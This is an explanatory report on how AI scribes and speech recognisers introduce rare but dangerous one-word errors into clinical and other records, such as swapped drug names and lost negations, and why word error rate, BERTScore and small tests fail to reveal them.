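# Low-Salience, High-Consequence Errors in AI Summarisation and Transcription

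## How one wrong word enters a record

AI systems now transcribe what people say in clinics, courtrooms and social workers' visits, and often summarise it in a document that someone else will rely on. In medicine the usual product is the AI scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. Many of the mistakes these systems make are trivial, or so obvious that any reader would fix them. A few change a single word, such as a drug name, a dose or a "not", and leave a sentence that looks normal. Readers easily overlook these mistakes, and some could seriously harm a patient.

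In an invented case, a patient sees a doctor about persistent itching. The doctor says, "I'll start you on hydroxyzine 25 mg for the itching." Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. The scribe's draft note instead lists hydralazine 25 mg, a drug for high blood pressure. The name is spelled correctly, pharmacies stock that strength, and the doctor signs the note without noticing the error.

People confuse hydroxyzine and hydralazine without any help from AI, and an AI scribe adds new points at which the error can start. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, has received many reports of it. In one case in ISMP's *Be on the Lookout for Mix-Ups with Medicines That Share Similar Letters* (2023), a doctor prescribed hydroxyzine 25 mg for anxiety, but the pharmacy dispensed hydralazine 25 mg. The person took it for six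 days and felt dizzy before a doctor saw the bottle. In ISMP's *One drug pair name that often results in confusion*, the same swap sent a 21-year-old man to the emergency department with headaches, numb limbs and difficulty breathing. Doctors make the error too. Patient Care Online's *Top 10 Common Medication Errors* (2013) describes a clinician who wrote hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine for a three-year-old boy with eczema. A day later he was lethargic and confused, and his blood pressure was low.

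### From the room to the transcript

Kuhn (2026) sets out the stages in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and the device measures that signal thousands of times a second. A speech recogniser turns the measurements into a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and the clinician reviews the draft. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so anything the microphone missed is missing from every later stage, including what the doctor pointed at or thought without saying aloud.

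In the invented case, a cough over the second syllable of "hydroxyzine" would mask much of what distinguishes it from "hydralazine". Instead of leaving a gap, a recogniser can output a different drug name, because it computes which text best fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data, and more than one text may fit. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) lists medication names, units and quantities among the details that recognition errors can corrupt. The software also has to label who spoke. If it assigns the doctor's question "Any hydralazine in the past?" to the patient, the record may gain a drug the patient never took, even if every word is correct.

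*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors from audio to note. The study added background noise at set levels to 272 simulated consultations, then ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model with the same settings, so that any new errors had to come from the noise. One patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, but the noisy transcript said three or four steps. Two hours of intense pain became two days, which makes an urgent complaint look less urgent. Another patient said they did not see a circular rash, but the noisy transcript said they did. In the consultation of a patient with an aching ankle, the noisy transcript added the sentence "I take Metformin", which is a diabetes drug. The altered sentences are all good English, so little in them would signal an error to the language model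 that drafts the note.

### From the transcript to the signed note

The language model can introduce a wrong word even when the transcript is perfect. It filters, condenses and rewrites the transcript, producing text piece by piece according to what is likely to come next, so it can write "hydralazine" where the transcript has "hydroxyzine".

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested this stage alone. They had a language model write notes from existing transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 12,999 sentences it produced. The doctors found something that the transcript did not support in 191 sentences (1.47%). Of these 191 errors, 56 were errors of negation, and 84 were classed as major, meaning that they could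 change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. The number of major errors varied widely between set-ups. One revision of the prompt cut them from four to one across 25 notes, while a workflow that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 25 major errors. The error rate therefore depends on how the model is used as much as on the model itself.

Commercial products have the same weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave one scribe transcripts instead of audio, and 60 of its 282 notes (21.3%) still contained at least one failure that survived a hostile check by a panel of AI models. That count covers more than wrong words, and missing diagnoses were the largest group. One case resembles the invented example. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint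 as applied. Another scribe in the study, working from audio, replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The finished note doesn't show whether the recogniser or the language model made that swap.

The clinician's review is the last check before the note enters the record. Kuhn says errors get past it because a fluent draft looks like a colleague's work, which discourages close reading, and because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to notice. Clinicians do catch some errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent about individual AI-drafted notes. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication names, doses or instructions. Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent any comments,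 so an error rate can't be calculated from these figures.

A wrong word in a signed note leads to a wrong tablet only if someone acts on it. A colleague might renew the prescription from the note, or a hospital might copy the medication list at admission. Either may trust the word because a doctor has signed the note.

### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). It works on tokens. A token is one unit of text, usually a word or a number; Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, simply split their transcripts at the spaces. To calculate the rate, an evaluator lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the differences. A substitution is a wrong token in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing token, and an insertion is an extra token.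 With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The doctor's sentence has ten tokens, from "I'll" to "itching", which makes the arithmetic easy.

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| I'll start you on hydralazine 25 mg for the itching | 1 substitution | 10% |
| I'll start you on hydroxyzine 25 mg for itching | 1 deletion | 10% |
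| I'll start you on hydroxyzine 25 mg for the um itching | 1 insertion | 10% |
| I'll start you on the hydroxyzine 25 mg for itching | 1 insertion, 1 deletion | 20% |

The transcript with the wrong drug scores the same as the one with a stray "um". The last transcript is harmless but scores twice as badly. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which one substitution reverses the meaning by turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". In a 1,500-word consultation, one such error changes the word error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it barely shows in an average.

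The formula also needs a correct transcript, which someone has to produce by listening to the recording. Karbalaie and colleagues point out that most places that use scribes have no such transcript. A doctor who has just finished a consultation therefore normally has no WER for it.

Errors in notes need different terms, because a good note shortens and rewords the conversation, and a word-by-word comparison would count those changes as errors. An omission is a fact established in the conversation that the note leaves out. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the source does not support. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information and incorrect information among the clinical hazards of these products.

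Whether a reviewer finds a fabrication depends on what they check the note against. Suppose the doctor said "hydroxyzine", the recogniser produced "hydralazine", and the language model copied it faithfully. A reviewer who compares the note with the transcript finds no discrepancy, and only the recording or the doctor's memory can expose the error. If the language model made the swap instead, the same reviewer finds both an omission (hydroxyzine) and a fabrication (hydralazine) in a single word. For the patient, both cases are the same wrong-drug error, with one real drug recorded in place of another. The doctors who worked for Asgari and colleagues checked against transcripts, so their 1.47% figure excludes any errors a recogniser would have made beforehand.

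### Frequency, salience and consequence

Three properties of an error are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often it happens. Salience is how likely a reader is to notice it without checking the source. Consequence, or severity, is how much harm it would do if left uncorrected.

The hydroxyzine swap is uncommon. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied a hospital system that interrupted prescribers when a patient's problem list contained no condition that matched the drug. After two of the 4,346 such alerts for hydralazine, the prescriber dropped the order and ordered hydroxyzine instead. The true number of swaps is probably higher, since this counts only those that prescribers caught, but it would have to be many times higher for the error to be common. Serious doubt about what a speaker said seems to be fairly rare too.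 When Karbalaie and colleagues ran eight recognisers over recordings of medical teaching, three or fewer matched the majority's choice of word at only 2.5% of positions. Those were prepared talks with one speaker each, and a real consultation is harder to transcribe.

Fox and colleagues use "salience" in their data to mean how important a finding is. Here it means how noticeable an error is, and an important error can be nearly invisible. The definition of consequence includes the words "if nobody corrected it". Ellis and colleagues made the same assumption when they asked clinicians whether a transcription error, left uncorrected, would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Without this assumption, an error would count as mild merely because everyone spots it.

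Four short examples show how far the two properties can come apart.

| Error | Salience | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "Good mornign" for "Good morning" | High | None |
| "I'll start you on high ducks scene 25 for each in" for the prescription | High | Possibly high, but a reader would stop and ask |
| "Hydralazine 25 mg" for "hydroxyzine 25 mg" | Low | High |
| "I see that circular rash" for "I don't see that circular rash" | Low | High |

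Of the four transcripts, the garbled prescription has the most wrong tokens, but it is probably one of the safer ones because no pharmacist could fill it. The drug swap and the missing "not" each affect only one token and leave a sentence that still makes sense.

Even trained people looking straight at a drug can mistake it for one with a similar name. Pharmacy Connection, the magazine of the Ontario College of Pharmacists, describes a case in which a pharmacy dispensed hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine. Both pharmacists were certain they had seen hydroxyzine, and the patient had already taken a dose by the time the pharmacy called.

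Salience also depends on the surrounding words. A pharmacist can spot the contradiction in "hydralazine 25 mg for itching", which disappears if the reason is left out. The three-year-old's prescription gave no reason for the drug, and the dose was within the normal range for hydralazine, so little in it could have alerted the pharmacist. ECRI's *Adopt strategies to manage look-alike and/or sound-alike medication name mix-ups* and Pharmacy Times' *Lookalike drug names lead to decades of confusion* recommend putting the purpose of the drug next to its name. A scribe that drops "for the itching" when tidying the plan makes the wrong drug harder to spot, though the omission looks minor on its own because the itching probably appears elsewhere in the note.

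### Records outside medicine

The same process can occur in records that have nothing to do with drugs. On July 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals of Indiana complained that a trial transcript attributed the state's closing argument to the trial court and contained numerous typos that changed the meaning of testimony. The court suspected generative AI. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), which quotes the decision, says the cause was almost certainly a speech-to-text draft that the court reporter failed to correct.

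CARE (2026) reports research by the Ada Lovelace Institute on British social work, which found 85 local authorities using AI transcription tools. Some official records contained false warnings of suicidal ideation. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says the tools do save time but could have serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly. Similar errors would be dropping "not" from "I did not hit him" in a police interview, or changing "fifteen thousand" to "fifty thousand" in a broker's call record.

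Medicine has by far the most evidence on these errors. This is partly because researchers can stage consultations with actors and know exactly what the note should contain, and partly because pharmacists were collecting reports of swapped drug names long before AI scribes existed.

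## Why averages hide rare errors

An aggregate metric, such as word error rate (WER), averages or sums results for all words, notes or criteria into a single score. A rare, dangerous error barely changes the score, because the score also covers thousands of harmless words and gives the error no extra weight. A small test may also contain no such error.

### Dilution

If a recogniser transcribes a 1,000-word consultation and its only mistake is writing "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine", the word error rate (WER) is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If it gets the drug right but drops 30 fillers such as "um" and "er", the WER is 30/1,000, or 3%, which is thirty times higher even though the omissions are harmless.

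The same thing happens to medical vocabulary as a whole. Let p be the share of words that are medical terms, and let e_med and e_other be the error rates on medical terms and on all other words. Leaving inserted words aside:

WER = p × e_med + (1 − p) × e_other

In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) found that medical terms made up 2.70% of the tokens in one set of mock primary-care consultations. A recogniser that got every medical term wrong and every other word right would therefore have a WER of only 2.7%. A more realistic improvement, halving the error rate on medical terms from 20% to 10%, would lower the WER by 0.27 percentage points, less than half the margin of error on any of the overall WERs that Behling reports for those consultations.

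Pooling dilutes the error further. Evaluators usually add up the errors in all their recordings and divide by the total number of words. Jiang and colleagues did this for WER in their noise experiment, but they also calculated a negation error rate, which is the share of consultations in which at least one clinically relevant finding flipped between present and absent. If each of their 272 consultations had 1,000 words, a single flipped finding would add 1/272,000 to the WER, or about 0.0004 percentage points, and 1/272 to the negation error rate, or about 0.37 points. The second increase is a thousand times larger because the denominator is consultations instead of words. The negation error rate loses some detail, however, since a consultation with five flipped findings counts the same as a consultation with one.

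### Every token costs the same

A more general error rate would give each error its own cost, c, and divide the total by the number of words:

Weighted error rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / N

Word error rate (WER) gives every error a weight of 1. This assumption is easy to miss because the usual formula doesn't show any weights. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) states that WER, by definition, treats every type of error as equally important. *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018) cites criticism of WER from 2004 and describes later proposals to penalise errors on important words more heavily.

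Equal costs can put a more dangerous system first. In this invented example, two systems each transcribe ten consultations of 1,000 words:

| System | Dropped fillers | Wrong drugs | WER | Total cost if one wrong drug equals 100 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 3.00% | 300 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 1.05% | 600 |

System B has a much lower WER. If one wrong drug is as bad as w dropped fillers, system A's errors are as bad as 300 dropped fillers and system B's are as bad as 100 + 5w. These totals are equal when w is 40, so A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong drug is more than 40 times as bad as a missing "um".

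Real systems can also rank differently depending on which errors are counted. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, ran seven recognisers on ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and discussions. They measured both word error rate (WER) and how often each system lost or wrongly added key phrases, such as product names and technical terms. On the English half, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a lower WER than StepAudio 3 ASR Max (5.95% against 6.27%) but a higher key-phrase error rate (14.87% against about 7.5%). The size of the key-phrase gap may be misleading, because Wei and Zhao chose many of the clips based on errors by Qwen and two other systems, not StepAudio. Even so, the two measures rank the systems differently on the same clips.

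Weighting errors unequally would require someone to choose the weights. Wei and Zhao point out that it is unclear whether an error in a key name should count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as one in a filler word, since subtitles and in-car controls have different needs. They avoid the question in their own measure by counting only key phrases, which amounts to giving those phrases a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

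Some medical metrics likewise count only medical terms. This removes most of the dilution, but an error in any term on the list still counts the same. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) notes that such a metric records "ampicillin" for "amoxicillin" as one substitution, although the two antibiotics differ in their uses and the bacteria they act on. Ordinary WER does worse here because it counts the wrong antibiotic as one error and "high tension" for "hypertension" as two, though a doctor would probably understand "high tension".

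The score also depends on what counts as one unit. If a recogniser writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", one of the two words is correct in a word-by-word count, even though lispro acts quickly and glargine acts slowly. Behling therefore scores each multi-word name as a single unit. But a list of medical terms is unlikely to include "not", and Behling's also leaves out bare numbers, so a lost negation or a change from 10 mg to 100 mg would normally leave this kind of score unchanged.

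### Similar words, similar scores

To allow for rewording, many evaluators of notes and summaries compare meanings instead of words, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word or a longer text. Evaluators usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

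Models learn these vectors from the words that appear near each word. Amlodipine and nifedipine belong to the same class of blood-pressure drugs, and doctors mention both near words such as "hypertension" and "ankle swelling", so their vectors tend to be similar. In *Development of a Pipeline for Adverse Drug Reaction Identification in Clinical Notes*, Siegersma, Evers and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors on 277,398 Dutch cardiology notes and found a similarity of 0.85 between amlodipine and nifedipine. Lisinopril, which lowers blood pressure in a different way, scored 0.82 against amlodipine, slightly higher than the 0.81 for barnidipine, which is in amlodipine's own class.

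This closeness was useful to Siegersma and colleagues, who wanted to find mentions of drugs in messy notes. They set their thresholds so that a search for one drug would also catch misspellings and close relatives. The same closeness is a problem when the task is to check that the note names the right drug.

A common metric called BERTScore applies cosine similarity token by token. As *Clinical BERTScore* (2023) sets it out, each token in the correct text takes the score of its most similar token in the machine's text, and the average of these scores is the recall, R. The same calculation in the other direction gives the precision, P. The two then combine:

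BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a machine writes "nifedipine" instead of "amlodipine" in the ten-token instruction "Start amlodipine 5 mg once a day for blood pressure". If the nine unchanged tokens each score 1 and the swapped pair scores 0.85, then P and R are both (9 + 0.85)/10, or 0.985, and so is the BERTScore. The wrong drug lowers the score by 1.5 points out of 100, whereas it would add 10 points to WER. Both metrics average the error over the whole sentence, but BERTScore has already reduced it by counting the two drug names as similar. The figures would differ in practice, because BERTScore computes each token's vector from the whole sentence. Since the rest of the sentence is identical, that could make the two drugs' vectors even more similar.

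*Clinical BERTScore* proposes a partial remedy that combines the ordinary score with a second score calculated only on medical words. If the two are weighted equally and the drug name is the only medical word in the instruction, the result is (0.985 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.92. The penalty is more than five times as large, but the wrong drug still gets a high score.

Negation causes even more trouble. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models on pairs of medical phrases:

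| Pair | General model 1 | General model 2 | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack" and "Myocardial infarction" (same meaning) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" (opposite meanings) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

All three models gave the opposites higher similarity scores than the synonyms. Training on medical text raised both scores, but the opposites still scored higher. The paper recommends fixed categories instead of similarity scores wherever negation matters.

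A small change can have less effect on a similarity score when the text is longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserted the words "very well" into a long sentence about research grants, which gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two versions raised it to 0.98. In *MedMeta* (2026), six language-model set-ups wrote conclusions for medical meta-analyses, once from the correct material and once from negated material. Average BERTScores were between 0.835 and 0.855 in both conditions. Four of the six set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated material, though the differences were within the margin of error. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also found that, in medical reports, BERTScore was robust to harmless rewording but penalised clinically significant errors too little.

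### When a test finds no errors

If an evaluator counts wrong-drug errors instead of using averages, a short test will probably contain none, which is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

Let p now be the probability that one trial contains the error, where a trial might be a note with one prescription. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

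(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They stated it for samples larger than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists also use it to calculate an upper limit for the rate of a side effect that nobody saw in a drug's trials.

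| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Does not apply |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Suppose a buyer tests an AI scribe on two recordings, as one tender specifies, and both transcripts are clean. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 gives p = 0.78, so at the 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a system that fails on up to 78% of recordings. Hardly anyone would expect a commercial product to be that bad, but that expectation has to be based on something other than the test.

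The calculation also works in the other direction. Research on medication errors gives a wrong-drug rate of 0.13% per prescription, which is a convenient figure for showing the scale of the problem. If a scribe had the same rate, the chance of seeing at least one error in 200 notes with one prescription each would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0013)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.23

So 77% of such tests would show no errors. An evaluator would need to check about 2,300 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

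Comparing two scribes is even harder. If one has an error rate of 0.13%, the other has twice that rate, and each is tested on 200 notes, neither will make an error in about 46% of such comparisons. In about one in seven, the safer scribe will make more errors than the other.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error, which is unlikely when the errors have low salience. If reviewers caught only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in the 200 notes would drop from 23% to 12%. A review that finds no errors therefore puts an upper limit only on the rate of errors that the reviewers would have caught.

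They also assume independent trials. An evaluator learns less from 200 recordings of one doctor than from recordings of 200 different doctors. Wei and Zhao allowed for this in their margins of error by grouping their 1,501 clips into 273 groups by source recording. An evaluator can get more errors from a small test by writing scripts full of easily confused drug names, but the resulting error rate applies to difficult names, not to ordinary notes.

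### From a rate to a number of patients

An error rate too low to show up in a test can still affect many people. At 0.13%, a million notes with one prescription each would contain about 1,300 wrong drugs. If each consultation had 1,000 words, those errors would add 0.00013 percentage points to the WER.

The expected total of 1,300 is correct if 0.13% is the right average across all million notes, even if the errors come in clusters. Clustering does affect how far the actual number could be from 1,300. If the errors were independent, it would usually fall between about 1,230 and 1,370. The real range may be wider, because thousands of clinics can run the same model. Suppose nine versions of a scribe never swap the drug, while a tenth does so in 1.3% of notes. The average over the ten versions is still 0.13%, but a million notes from any one version would contain either no wrong drugs or about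 13,000. Testing one of the nine safe versions would not reveal the tenth version's errors.

A more doubtful assumption can enter when someone extends the sum from errors to harm:

Wrong drugs acted on = notes × P(error) × P(clinician misses it) × P(someone acts on it)

Each probability after the first has to be specific to wrong-drug errors. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of all errors in their draft notes but only 50% of wrong-drug errors. Using the overall rate would give an estimate of 130 of the 1,300 wrong-drug errors left in signed notes, when the true number would be 650. It would also assume that an error's type doesn't affect its chance of being caught, which is least likely to be true of errors that are hard to notice.

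### Where word error rate works

WER has outlasted more than twenty years of criticism, and it has advantages. Given a correct transcript, a computer can calculate it almost instantly, and two laboratories that use the same files and the same rules for tidying the text will get the same number. In *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) say that a metric for ranking systems across different papers should be "unfoolable", with no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system. They object that embedding scores depend on a particular model, so results are comparable only when everyone uses the same one. They accept that some errors matter more than others, but argue that people's intuitions about errors differ and are hard to turn into a formula.

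How well WER tracks danger depends on the mix of errors. If s is the share of a system's errors that are dangerous, then:

Dangerous errors = s × WER × N

When two systems have similar values of s, the one with the lower WER is safer. A large enough drop in WER is reassuring even if s rises. If WER falls from 20% to 5%, the number of dangerous errors can increase only if s more than quadruples. WER is therefore a reasonable guide to progress over the years, and an easy way to detect a faulty microphone or an update that has damaged the recogniser. It is a poor guide to which of two good systems is safer when their WERs are close. In Wei and Zhao's English test, the WERs were 5.95% and 6.27%, so a relative difference of about 5% in s is enough to make the system with the lower WER the less safe one.

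Wei and Zhao found that, for all seven recognisers, clips with more word errors also had more errors in key phrases. For Whisper, a widely used recogniser, the key-phrase error rate rose from 3.6% in clips where fewer than 2% of words were wrong to 49.8% in clips where at least 20% were. Part of this link is automatic, because a wrong key phrase is also a word error. But even in the clips with fewer than 2% word errors, the seven recognisers had key-phrase error rates between 3.6% and 7.9%.

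## Tests of accuracy metrics against clinicians' judgement

Researchers have tested whether accuracy scores miss dangerous errors by asking clinicians to rate real transcription errors and comparing the ratings with the scores. Word error rate (WER) correlates only weakly with the ratings for single utterances, and somewhat better for whole systems. Counting only errors that involve medical terms doesn't reliably improve the correlation.

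### Ratings of single errors

Ellis and colleagues collected 298 patient utterances and paired what the patient said with what a commercial speech recogniser wrote. Real calls in which an automated agent followed up patients after cataract surgery supplied 123 of the utterances, and mock primary-care consultations supplied the other 175. Two ophthalmologists read each pair with the preceding turns of the conversation. They rated the error 0 if it left their understanding of the patient's condition unchanged, 1 if it changed it with minimal clinical impact, and 2 if the impact was significant. In the instructions, transcribing "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty" as "Well it's painful" counts as a 2, while making a social smoker sound like someone who also vapes counts as a 1.

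The doctors gave the same rating in 79% of cases. Some of that is luck, because most of the errors were harmless and two people who usually answer 0 will often agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors' kappa was 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%. Most of their disagreements were about whether to rate an error 0 or 1. They then met and agreed on a final rating for each pair.

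Ellis and colleagues then ran 28 metrics on 278 of the pairs, leaving out 20 that differed only in fillers such as "um". They converted error rates so that a higher score always meant a better transcript, then calculated how much lower the average score was for severe errors than for harmless ones. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a metric and the doctors put errors in the same order. It is 0 if the two orders are unrelated and 1 if they match. The table leaves out tau's minus signs, which only show whether a metric measures quality or error.

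| Metric | What it compares | Score for severe errors minus score for harmless ones | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | Words | −0.148 | 0.21 |
| Character error rate | Characters | −0.062 | 0.23 |
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | −0.097 | 0.13 |
| chrF | Short runs of characters | −0.257 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | Token embeddings | −0.215 | 0.23 |
| SBERT similarity | Sentence embeddings | −0.309 | 0.32 |
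| Clinical BLEURT | Meaning, using a model tuned on medical notes | −0.196 | 0.38 |
| NLI, smallest model | Whether each version implies the other | −0.508 | 0.42 |

Tau is the fairer comparison because it uses only the order of the scores, and some metrics spread their scores over a wider range than others. BERTScore did barely better than WER. Natural language inference (NLI) models did best. They assess whether one sentence follows from another, so they may detect a lost "not", but their tau of 0.42 is still far from a reliable ranking. Among the metrics that count overlapping runs of text, chrF beat all five edit-distance metrics, including WER, on both measures. Ellis and colleagues call this family the weakest, which is true of BLEU-4 but not of chrF.

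All 28 metrics scored one dangerous transcript as better than a harmless one. In the dangerous case, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" and went on to describe the lips, but the transcript had "not so". The doctors rated this error a 2, because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction and the transcript lost the patient's denial. In the harmless case, a patient asked about nausea said they had "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The doctors rated that a 0. The dangerous transcript had a WER of 12% and a BERTScore of 0.97, while the harmless one had 33% and 0.89. Ellis and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the pair doesn't show how often it happens.

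The sample makes the metrics look worse than they would in ordinary use. Ellis and colleagues excluded perfect transcripts and added bad ones, so the average WER was about 50%. Perfect transcripts have no errors and do no harm, so including them would have raised every correlation. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a metric separates dangerous errors from harmless ones than of how well it separates good transcripts from bad ones.

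Clinical BERTScore, from 2023, was an earlier attempt to include clinicians' views. Ellis and colleagues describe it as matching clinicians' preferences better than WER, but on specialised, non-conversational speech. A clinician's preference for one transcript over another also doesn't show how much harm they think an error could do.

### Ratings of whole systems

A buyer needs to know which system makes the fewest dangerous errors overall. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, recorded one person reading 100 published surgical case reports and ran the recordings through eight systems. Two reviewers marked the low-salience, high-consequence errors, those that changed the meaning in a way a reader would not immediately notice and that could affect care. They agreed closely on which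 errors belonged in that group, with a kappa of 0.92.

The last column below shows the share of each system's errors that were clinically significant. This share corresponds to s in the previous section's formula for dangerous errors.

| System | Median WER | Median WER on clinical terms | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1,248 | 42 | 3.4% |
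| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 5.7% | 1,528 | 89 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 19.4% | 2,811 | 89 | 3.2% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 13.1% | 2,850 | 87 | 3.1% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 19.4% | 3,417 | 143 | 4.2% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 21.5% | 3,337 | 77 | 2.3% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 10.7% | 3,818 | 177 | 4.6% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9% | 24.0% | 4,147 | 145 | 3.5% |

Tortus and Whisper had almost the same WER, but Tortus made nearly twice as many significant errors. Heidi Health made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper in total, but its number of significant errors was slightly higher. The share of errors that were significant varied by a factor of 2.5 between systems, which is enough to reverse a ranking by WER.

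WER was still somewhat informative. The system with the lowest WER also had the fewest significant errors, and the two with the highest WERs had the most. The rank correlation with the number of significant errors, where 1 would mean identical rankings, is about 0.66 for WER, about 0.80 for BERTScore, and only about 0.26 for WER on clinical terms, which ought to be the most relevant of the three. With eight systems, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that measuring errors on clinical terms is enough.

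Dragon Medical One accounts for much of the weak result for clinical terms. This dictation product, trained on medical vocabulary, had the third-lowest error rate on clinical terms but made the largest number of significant errors. It wrote "Xarelto 40 mg", a blood thinner, for "esomeprazole 40 mg", a drug for stomach acid, and "vasectomy" for "sleeve gastrectomy". A recogniser strongly biased towards medical words may be more likely to replace a misrecognised word with a different medical word, which a reader is less likely to question than gibberish. Nix, James and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony for Speech-to-Text*, also report that Dragon inserted medical terms nobody had spoken, though they work for Corti, which sells a competing product.

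Of the 23,156 errors in the 800 transcripts, the reviewers judged 849 clinically significant, and only 53 of those, about one in 440 of all errors, could have led to severe harm or death. Twenty-one of the 53 were errors in medication names or doses. In one transcript, 300 mg of aspirin became 75 mg. Doctors use both doses for different purposes, so a reader could not tell from the number alone that it was wrong.

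GPT-5 fixed 51 of the 89 significant errors in GPT-4o Transcribe's transcripts and introduced four new ones. It could use context to correct a misspelled antibiotic, but it did not correct a "60%" that had been transcribed as "6%". All these figures come from one person reading prepared text in a controlled setting, and the published case reports may have been in GPT-5's training data.

### Counting only medical terms

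In MedWER, Behling takes the idea of counting only medical terms and makes it reproducible. Similar metrics usually rely on a language model or a commercial service to find the medical terms in each transcript, so an update to that service can change the score of an unchanged transcript. Behling uses a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury from public Canadian and American sources. The method has four steps:

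1. Software puts the correct transcript and the machine's transcript into the same format, so that "five hundred" and "500" match.
2. It calculates ordinary WER.
3. It reads each transcript from left to right, looks for the longest listed term that starts at each word, keeps that term as a single unit and discards every word that belongs to no term. It then calculates WER on what is left, which Behling calls medical-WER.
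4. It adds up the errors from all the recordings and divides by the total number of words, or of medical terms for medical-WER.

Suppose a doctor dictates "No chest pain, continue insulin glargine 10 units", and the list contains every medical name in the table below. The filter keeps only two terms, "chest pain" and "insulin glargine".

| What the recogniser writes | What the filter keeps | Medical-WER |
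|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, continue insulin glargine 10 units | chest pain, insulin glargine | 0% |
| No chest pain, continue insulin glargine 100 units | chest pain, insulin glargine | 0% |
| No chest pain, continue insulin lispro 10 units | chest pain, insulin lispro | 50% |
| No chest pain, continue Lantus 10 units | chest pain, Lantus | 50% |

The metric filters out the lost "no" and the tenfold overdose before calculating a score. Behling excludes bare numbers on purpose, because otherwise every number in a conversation would count as a medical term. The last two rows get the same score, even though Lantus is a brand name for glargine and lispro is a different insulin.

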